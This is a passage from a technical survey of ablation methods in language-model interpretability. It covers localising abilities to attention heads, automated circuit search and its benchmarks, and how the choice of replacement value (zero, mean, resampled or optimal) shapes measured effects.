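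For GSM8K on Llama-3.1-8B, the team used 100 masks with 2% of the heads off. Each mask therefore removed about 20 heads, and each head was off in only about two of the 100 runs. (Anyone repeating this should enter accuracy in percentage points. With the paper's penalty of 0.01 and accuracies written as fractions, a head that is off in 2% of the runs would need a damage of about 51 points before its estimate left zero.)

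### What five heads can cost

Zeroing five of the 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B reduced GSM8K accuracy from 82.6% to 22.1%, while the average score on the general tests fell by 1.0 point. The table gives the damage on each target task in points, with the standard deviation over three random seeds. For swearing, the score is the number of swear words the model produces, as a percentage of the number the intact model produces.

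| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 32.7 ± 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 16.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 18.3 ± 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 27.7 ± 10.3 |
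| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 30.1 ± 10.7 |

The general average fell by no more than 3.7 points in any of the 24 cases. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 points, compared with 40.6 for the selected heads. Mean ablation of the selected heads still lowered the score by 36.3 points.

Ablating the heads can also lower scores on a dataset that was not used to choose them. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the heads chosen on GSM8K lowered the score on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations, by 60.2 points, and ablating those chosen on Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. This is good evidence that the search did not just find heads for some quirk of one dataset. The result was different in Llama-3.2-1B, where ablating the GSM8K heads lowered the GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1% but the Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%,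 and the two sets of five heads do not overlap.

The best support comes from outside the study. In Llama-3.1-8B, greedy search, one-shot search and both variants of the random-mask method rank heads 15.13 and 16.21 in the top five for GSM8K. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already singled out the same two heads in 2024 while studying how that model does arithmetic. They reported that one attends to the second number in a sum and the other to the first. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, used a third kind of method and also ranked both heads highly on addition, subtraction and sums with months. Three methods would be unlikely to settle on the same two heads out of 1,024 if those heads had no particular connection with arithmetic.

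### Heads that everything depends on

Some heads were far from selective. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing head 1.29 alone lowered scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on programming and 37.9 on the general tests. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first two layers.

Without head 1.29, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated one sentence of its working on GSM8K, and it answered every MBPP exercise with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. It could still swear and rhyme about as well as before, so the term "universal" is slightly too strong. Another of these heads, 0.31, attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. Huang's layer-0 and layer-1 heads in GPT-2 small may be similar to this group, since ablating them did such broad damage.

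The random-mask method sometimes returns universal heads, which the team removed from the lists by hand. This is reasonable if the aim is to find selective heads, but it means that part of the selectivity in the results comes from the filter. A filtered list therefore can't show that most of the heads a task needs are specific to it.

It is also easy to mistake a test's format for an ability. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing head 0.22 lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.9% to about 25%, the score for guessing among four answers. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, fell in the same way. But the score on ARC Challenge, a science test that is also multiple-choice, fell by only 0.1 points, so the head probably has to do with how MMLU and WMDP pose their questions rather than with factual knowledge.

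The same worry applies to the headline result for Qwen2.5-7B. GSM8K requires a model to write out several steps of working, while the general tests only compare the probabilities of given answers. Heads that the model needs for writing any long answer would therefore look like mathematics heads. Four of the five GSM8K heads listed for this model are in layers 0 and 1, where the universal heads are, and one of them, 0.25, is also on its list for rhyming. Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence for mathematics heads despite its smaller fall, because ablating its heads also lowered its score on Arithmetic, which scores given answers as the general tests do.

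### How firm the lists are

An accuracy measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 78.5% of GSM8K right, and 100 questions, this is 4.1 points, so a 95% interval runs about 8 points either way.

Comparing two models on the same 100 questions removes some of this error, because only answers that change count. If an ablation breaks 12 answers and repairs 7, accuracy falls by 5 points, with a standard error of 4.3. A 28-point drop, like the one from ablating the top GSM8K head in Llama-3.1-8B, is easy to distinguish from this noise, but a 3-point drop isn't, so chance largely determines which of many heads with such small effects are listed.

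The lists bear this out. Bair and colleagues took the one-shot greedy ranking as the truth and counted how many of its top five heads the random-mask method recovered. With 100 masks the share was 0.33, which is 5 heads out of 15 over three seeds, and with 300 masks it was 0.53. Even for the top two heads alone it was only 0.50 with 100 masks. The greedy ranking is noisy too, so some of the disagreement is its own fault. Still, the method is better at finding some set of five heads that does great damage than at finding the same five twice:

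| Target task, Llama-3.1-8B | Greedy (5,120 evaluations) | One-shot (1,024) | Random masks (100 to 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| MBPP | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The simpler variant, which lets chance decide how often each head is off, needed 100 to 400 masks and usually did worse.

These counts somewhat understate how many evaluations the random masks need, because they leave out tuning. The number of masks and the share of heads per mask have to suit the task, and the recommended way to choose them is to try three values of each. If every combination gets fresh masks, that takes 3 × (100 + 200 + 300) = 1,800 evaluations, more than one-shot search needs in total. Random masks do save evaluations for someone who already knows good settings or has a much larger model.

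Of the four tasks, the evidence is weakest for swearing. Six of its 12 prompts were used to find the heads, and the final test reused those six along with the other six. In the two larger Qwen models, the standard deviation over seeds was about 30 points. With three seeds, the average damage of 32.6 points in the 14B model has a standard error of about 17.

The team also suggests that larger models localise abilities more strongly. Their GSM8K results give little reason to think so. As a share of the intact score, the loss from smallest to largest was 69%, 62% and 52% in the Llama models, and 50%, 73% and 51% in the Qwen models. The intact 14B model scored only 45.8%, far below the 7B model, so the automatic scorer may have rejected correct answers over their format. There are slips in the reporting as well. The paper gives Qwen2.5-3B 32 layers, and so 512 heads, but lists important heads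 in layers 32 and 33, which would not exist in such a model. (It has 36 layers and 576 heads.)

None of this affects the findings about the two arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B, but it does undermine any reading of a list of five heads as complete. Bair and colleagues call the heads necessary but not sufficient, since a model that kept these heads but lost most of the others did quite poorly.

### When removing heads helps

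If particular heads serve particular tasks, some heads might interfere with others. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, a follow-up from the same university, tested this with stricter separation between the questions used to choose heads and those used to test them. The search ablates each head alone, keeps the ten whose removal helps most, and then tries all 165 pairs and triples of those ten. In all twelve combinations of three models and four tasks, removing the chosen heads raised accuracy on new questions. The largest gain was on Arithmetic, where SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Other gains are too small to mean much by themselves, such as Qwen2.5-3B's 1.4 points on 1,000 questions, where the standard error of a single accuracy is about 1 point.

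The paper also shows how training could produce such a head. Take a simplified attention model that learns two tasks at once. Both contain a signal $U$, which is either 1 or −1. Task 1 requires the model to ignore $U$, and task 2 requires it to multiply $U$ by $a$. A model that uses one multiplier $c$ for both tasks has a total squared error of

$$c^2 + (a-c)^2$$

which is smallest at $c = a/2$. Each task is then left with an error of $a^2/4$. The paper proves that, under its conditions, training from small random weights gathers the conflicting signal in one head. Removing that head sets $c$ to zero, which lowers the error on task 1 to zero and raises the error on task 2 to $a^2$. Here the localisation is real, and it arises from ordinary training without anything that rewards tidiness. Whether the heads in SmolLM3 have the same origin is unknown.

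### Automated circuit search

Other work automates the search for whole circuits, beginning with ACDC, a program that Arthur Conmy and colleagues described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC treats the model as a graph in which an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. It works backwards from the output and replaces the value on one edge at a time with that edge's value on a counterfactual prompt. If the model's answer changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that these edges covered all five types of component in the circuit that people had found by hand.

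Patching thousands of edges in turn is slow. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the score. If $a$ is a component's output on the original prompt and $a'$ its output on the counterfactual one, then

$$\Delta \approx (a-a')\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

Two forward runs give the outputs, and one backward pass gives every slope. The estimate fails where the score is not close to linear in $a$. Suppose the score equals $a$ up to $a = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Patching from $a = 3$ to $a' = 0$ lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated damage is zero. Integrated gradients, a refinement, averages the slope between $a'$ and $a$. The average here is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the correct damage of 1. The version for edges, EAP-IG, became a standard method.

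*CircuitKIT* (2026) compares several of these programs on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. ACDC took 3,322 seconds, including the evaluation, and recovered 13% of the known heads. Plain edge attribution patching took 66 seconds and recovered 60%. Another program, CDT, recovered none of the known heads, yet its circuit scored a perfect 1.0 for faithfulness under zero ablation. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a program has found the known heads.

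Since 2025 researchers have compared such methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks the components or edges. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to half, patches everything else from a counterfactual prompt, and computes faithfulness. A faithfulness of 0 matches the model with everything patched, and 1 matches the intact model. The benchmark summarizes the results with two measures. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the fraction kept, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

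*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported on the first open competition. Averaging several methods did best on CPR, and discarding edges whose effect changed sign from sample to sample did especially well on CMD. The paper found no clear winner because the ranking depended on which summary metric was used. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reported the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 using relevance patching, which replaces the slope with a modified signal.

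By September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka Attribution, led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method gives every component a score. At each training step, it draws a random number of components to keep and adjusts the scores so that the kept components preserve the right answer.

A CPR of 5.6 is odd, because a circuit that behaved like the full model at every size would score 1. A much higher score means the kept components favour the right answer much more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that suppress the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads. Arora and colleagues name this as a flaw of CPR. They add that large circuits dominate the score, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

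A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, attributed most of the lead in CPR to this overshoot. They ran their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test questions. They subtracted CMD from 1, so that higher is better, and summed the results over the twelve combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0. Matryoshka Attribution is currently the best method for CPR, but a researcher who wants a circuit that behaves like the model has good reason to prefer JuntaLearner.

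MIB measures only faithfulness, but the localisation view rests on the damage from removing the set of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured that damage. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour that disappears when they patch the top-ranked heads, where 1 means as much as patching all heads. "Net" is kill minus the average share lost on other tasks. They averaged both over sets of 1 to about 25 heads, giving small sets more weight, for five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

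| Method of ranking heads | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head alone | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The method that scores highest on CPR ranks fourth on both kill and net. Patching each head alone, the oldest method, scores almost as well as the best, but on Llama-3.1-8B it took 97 minutes, compared with 14 to 16 for JuntaLearner. The difference between kill and net is the average loss on other tasks, which is 0.17 for the top method. That looks like more collateral damage than the point or two Bair and colleagues found, though the units may explain some of the gap, since kill and net use logit differences instead of accuracy.

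Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found hardly any selectivity. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and zeroed them. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

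This is a serious objection to the claim that any automatically found circuit carries an ability. It is a weaker objection to the claim about attention heads, because Li and Subramani built their circuits from the top 10% of all components, which could include whole MLPs. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLPs made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLPs, so a circuit of about 23 components includes most of the MLPs whatever the task is. Zeroing that many MLPs can be expected to ruin performance on every task. When Li and Subramani instead built circuits from individual MLP neurons, ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's circuit.

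## The view that an ablation compares the model with a chosen replacement

Li and Subramani tested circuits by zeroing them, although they call zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. They therefore repeated their main experiments with average outputs in place of zeros. A stronger position is that the replacement is part of what the experiment measures, which makes a second run like this more than a robustness check. On this view, a component has no effect size independent of its replacement. The measured damage is the difference between the intact model and a model with another value in place of the component's output, so changing that value changes which two models are being compared.

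### The mean and the deviation

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, split a head's output on prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over some set of reference prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the output's deviation from that average on this prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt gives later layers no information about the prompt, yet zeroing it can greatly harm the model's performance because those layers were trained with that vector in the sum.

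In a hypothetical example, three heads each output a single number, which the model adds to its final output. Damage is the squared distance between the ablated and intact outputs.

| | Output on four prompts | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head P | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Head Q | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Head R | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes P look nearly twice as important as Q. Under mean ablation P doesn't matter at all and Q matters most. If $\sigma^2$ is the average squared deviation, the three damages are

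$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = \mu^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = \sigma^2, \qquad \Delta_{\text{resample}} = 2\sigma^2$$

Resampling costs twice as much as the mean because it takes away one prompt's deviation and puts in another's.

So in a real model, zero and mean ablation should disagree most where average activations are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) supports this. It used both methods to ablate the 1% of units most closely tied to each of a range of grammatical phenomena. In models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ clearly from zero.

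Other results fit the same pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the five mathematics heads identified in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* lowered the score on bare calculations by 60.2 points with zeros and 55.4 with means. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the individual entries in the head outputs of Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros and to 49.7% with means.

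So the choice of replacement seems to matter most in GPT-2, which much of the literature is based on. Agreement between the two methods in a Llama model is no reason to trust a zero-ablation result from GPT-2 small, such as Huang's list of heads.

### Four replacements

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last method in this table and compared it with the other three.

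| Method | Replacement | What happens to the output's two parts | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Both go | None |
| Mean | $\mu$ | The deviation goes | One pass over the reference prompts |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | Another prompt's deviation takes the place of this one's | One more run per prompt |
| Optimal | $v^*$ | The deviation goes and the constant changes | A training run for each component or set |

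Zero ablation needs no reference prompts, and it corresponds to deleting the head from the network, as an engineer who wants a smaller model would do. However, the engineer could also replace the head with a constant by adding it to the layer's bias, which requires almost no extra computation or storage. The weakness of zero ablation is that zero may lie far outside the range of the head's outputs. Training with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, would teach a model to treat zero as a sign that a part is missing. But Li and Janson point out that this produces a different model, and that dropout favors parts that duplicate each other's work.

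The choice of prompts matters in mean ablation because the average keeps whatever those prompts have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so their replacement still carried the information that the sentence is about people and needs a name next. Averaging separately at each token position causes another problem when prompts differ in length, as IOI prompts do. If one prompt is longer than all the rest, the "average" at its last position is its own activation. Li and Janson, who averaged over 20,000 prompts, avoided this by averaging each position separately only up to the length of the shortest prompt and pooling all later positions.

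A mean can also be a value that the component never outputs. Head Q in the example outputs 3 or −3, so its mean is 0. Suppose a later MLP uses only the absolute value of Q's output, which two neurons are enough to compute. That value is normally 3 on every prompt, but mean ablation makes it 0. Replacing Q's output with a constant 3 would do no damage. Pochinkov and colleagues show a similar distribution in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, where the activations of an attention neuron have two peaks, neither of them at zero.

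Resample ablation uses activations the model really produced, but may combine them in a way that no real prompt would. The replaced head's output comes from one prompt while the rest of the model is processing another. The less alike the prompts are, the worse this mismatch gets. In the task of completing a span of years, all of Li and Janson's prompts share one template. When they kept an optimised circuit and ablated everything else, the loss was 0.056 with resampling and 0.033 with means. IOI prompts come from many templates, so a swap can put the activation for a verb where the activation for a name should be. On that task the loss was 1.779 with resampling and 0.264 with means. Pochinkov and colleagues resampled from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text. In the Mistral experiment, this gave accuracies of 18% to 27%, compared with 49.7% for means.

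Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage on average over the task's prompts:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, s(x) - s(x;\, c \leftarrow v)\,\big]$$

There is no formula for $v^*$ in a real model, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. This is practical for a sweep over 144 heads but much less so for all 10,296 pairs, because the best constant for a head can change when another head is also ablated. The same dependence rules out using this method with ACDC, which would need new constants for every candidate circuit it tests.

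Li and Janson score an ablation by the negative of the KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if the two are identical. An ablation that makes the right answer more likely therefore also counts as damage, and no component can have negative damage.

### How much of the damage comes from the replacement

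Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while what they call spoofing inserts false information. A classifier with two possible inputs might rely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

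All four methods delete the same information, since none of the replacements depends on the current prompt. Optimal ablation must do the least damage of the four, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, which can't be less than the damage done by the best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of optimal ablation comes from spoofing.

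They measured this on IOI in GPT-2 small for 156 components (the 144 heads and 12 MLPs). They also patched each component from a counterfactual prompt with different names. This is not strictly an ablation, because the counterfactual prompt shares most of its words with the original prompt, so the patched value still depends on the original.

| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
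|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual patching | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times the damage of optimal ablation, resampling nearly six times, and mean ablation three times. Li and Janson interpret this to mean that most of the damage researchers had measured came from the replacement. For anyone who uses a sweep to choose heads, zero ablation's low rank correlation is more worrying than the inflated damage, because the inflation would matter little if it were the same for all heads.

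In the last two rows, counterfactual patching and optimal ablation nearly agree on the median component, but their average damage differs by a factor of more than eight. A minority of components must account for most of that gap, and these may well be the ones a researcher cares about.

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the canonical way to measure how well the model could have done without the component's information, and their proof supports that. But someone may want to know what the model *does* without a head, and a carefully trained constant is a favorable replacement. Li and Janson concede that optimal constants might activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They also concede that some components may have no neutral value, so part of the spoofing remains.

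Training the constants could amount to retraining the model, in which case almost any circuit would pass. Li and Janson tested this by comparing optimised circuits with random ones of similar size. The constants clearly can't make a random circuit perform the task. On IOI, with everything outside the circuit optimally ablated, the optimised circuit had a loss of 0.176 and random circuits averaged 2.723. For the task with years, the figures were 0.029 and 0.900.

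### The distribution-shift objection

A common objection to ablation is that it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the experiment measures how the model responds to nonsensical activations. This objection is usually made against zero ablation, but it also applies to the other methods. A mean may fall between the values that actually occur, resampled values may be inconsistent with the rest of the activations, and an optimal constant may lie outside the normal range.

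Li and Janson go further, arguing that nearly every intervention has this problem. The values inside a model are so closely related that, for example, a neuron's value can almost always be worked out from the other neurons in its layer. Changing one alone gives a combination that would practically never occur. They argue that the harm depends on how later layers respond to the oddity. An unusual value does no harm if later layers process it as they would a normal one, but replacing a value with one from a different prompt can do a lot of harm even when the new value is normal. This seems a better test than whether an activation is "in distribution", but it is harder to apply because researchers usually have to try several replacements to learn how later layers respond.

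### One head in Gemma-2-2B

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how much the results of two replacements can differ. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of 16,384. One feature responded when a word or phrase appeared for the second time, and the researcher looked for the head in layer 12 that caused this response.

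| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Replacing head 3's output with zeros makes the head look like the source of the feature. Replacing it with the mean output slightly strengthens the feature, and no head in the layer changes the feature by more than about 14% under mean ablation. However, a second feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods when the researcher ablated head 6.

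The researcher concluded that the link between head 3 and the feature had disappeared, but that may be too strong. The averages came from the same 2,000 test sequences, all of which contained a repeated token. If head 3 writes a signal for "something has been repeated", it writes that signal on every sequence, so the signal is part of $\mu$ and mean ablation leaves it in place. An average over ordinary text would have been a useful third comparison. The experiment shows that the feature depends on something constant in head 3's output across these sequences, but it doesn't show whether that constant is related to repetition. It also covers one layer of one model, and the percentages come from a single run.

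### Earlier warnings, and what changed

Zhang and Nanda had noticed this sensitivity some years before. Their 2023 paper, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before patching the original activations back in, one component at a time: adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, and replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Earlier work using noise had found that factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, is concentrated in the MLPs of the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of patching these layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

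On IOI they found part of the reason. In an ordinary run, the name mover heads gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they gave it 26% and the wrong name 21%. Restoring the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, brought back the full logit difference after a word swap but only 49% of it after noise, so the noise had damaged more than the information the experiment was about.

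They also found that using probability as the score can miss harmful heads. After a word swap, GPT-2 small gave the name that had been correct a probability of only 0.03, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Negative name mover head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just below their cutoff for counting a head as important. They did detect the head with the logit difference, which has no such lower limit. They recommended swapping words to corrupt the prompt and using the logit difference as the score.

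In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original paper. They varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they replaced activations with means or resampled values, and whether they ablated at every token position or spared the positions named in the circuit. Some combinations gave faithfulness above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating single connections while sparing the circuit's positions, which matches the original claim best, gave a median faithfulness well above 100%.

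The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the ratios. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model.

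Miller and colleagues' most instructive case is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known exactly. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which preserves that information, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods that relied on resampling, but scored them against the circuit that zero ablation implies, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that resampling implies, all three recovered it perfectly.

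Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and mean ablation to study only how the model picks between names. The compiled model provides the strongest argument for the relative view, because its mechanism is fully known and the two methods still give different answers.

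Later, Li and Janson found that the hand-made IOI circuit compares much better with optimised circuits under optimal ablation than under other methods. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-made one. Under the other methods, even smaller optimised circuits had 84% to 85% less. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, arguing that people who studied the model closely probably found the parts that matter. That argument is reasonable but somewhat circular, since ablation helped to establish the hand-made circuit.

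They also returned to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the noise with an optimal constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise, restoring any five layers recovered at most 20.2%. The average recovery in the middle layers fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Noise exaggerated a peak in Zhang and Nanda's comparison but blurred one here, so there is no simple correction for older results that used it.

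The MIB benchmark always patches from a counterfactual prompt. This makes scores comparable, but a ranking of methods under one replacement may not hold under another. When Arora and colleagues reran their comparison with zeros as the replacement, their own method still did well, but gradient-based methods that had been strong under counterfactual patching did much worse. A likely reason is that these methods estimate damage from a local slope, and zero is often further from the original value than a similar prompt's value is.

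### The case for zero when no average makes sense

The IOI task suits mean ablation because its prompts are short and alike. Park and colleagues studied models that write long solutions to competition mathematics problems. At the 500th token, a model may be setting up an equation in one solution and checking its answer in another, so an average over that position represents neither. They argue that a faithful reference set is hard to construct in such cases, and they chose zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of turning a group of heads off completely. They claim only that a large drop shows the heads are necessary under complete removal, and zeroing can support that claim.

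Park and colleagues' second argument is weaker. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, they mean-ablated five heads that they had linked to reasoning and, separately, five heads from the base model's circuit. Both ablations lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. They treat the similar drops as a shortcoming of mean ablation, but the two groups may matter about equally, and a researcher shouldn't prefer a method because it produces a difference. In the main experiment, on the same model and competition, zeroing the heads did produce a difference, but in the opposite direction from what the labels suggest. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the base-model heads.

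The lack of a sound average does not by itself make zero the only option, and they leave one alternative for future work. For circuits, Li and Janson trained one constant per component and used it at every position except the first, which requires no matching of positions between prompts. Whether this works for solutions thousands of tokens long is an open question, and the training would take a lot of compute.

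### What a study should report

If there is no single correct replacement, researchers have to report which one they used along with their result. For a mean, they should say which prompts went into the average, how many there were, and how the code handled prompts of different lengths. The number matters because Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily with the size of the reference set. For resampling, they should say whether the other prompt came from the same template. They should also report how they treated the first token, since Li and Janson left its activations alone because they are the same on every prompt, whereas a program that zeroes all positions removes them.

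A second replacement is worth testing alongside Huang's checks on the code, the score and the controls. Computing a mean takes only one extra pass over the prompts, and several 2026 papers already include a second replacement. For example, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses means for its main results and zeros as a check. Its faithfulness scores varied more with zeros. Also with zeros, one comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model preserved performance well when kept alone, although removing it did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit.

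The controls have to use the same replacement as the selected components. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.9% on average, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.8%. The first figure alone would overstate the effect of ablating the selected units in particular.

When two replacements give different results, the study should report both and, if possible, the size of the component's average output alongside its typical deviation from that average, which often explains the difference. It also helps to name the replacement in the claim so that other researchers can repeat the measurement. For example, "replacing head 5.5's output with its average over 1,000 sentences of ordinary text raises the loss by 0.4 nats" is more useful than "head 5.5 is worth 0.4 nats", which omits the replacement.

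## The view that an ablation result is a statistical estimate

If replacing head 5.5's output with its average raises the loss by 0.4 nats, that figure describes only the prompts tested. Another set might give 0.37 or 0.45, and if the researcher picked the head because it had the largest effect among 144 heads, the next figure will probably be lower. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat every explanation of how a model works as an estimate from limited data. They say a finding should come with a measure of its uncertainty and beat an explicit alternative hypothesis. Its target should also be identifiable, meaning that the evidence could, at least in principle, single out one answer.

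### The salmon and the random network

The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each of thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance.

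The equivalent of a dead salmon in AI is an untrained network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any mechanism that a method finds in it is spurious. Méloux and colleagues collect many examples of such spurious findings from other researchers. For example, sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and methods for matching a network's states to the steps of an algorithm can find a match in a random network.

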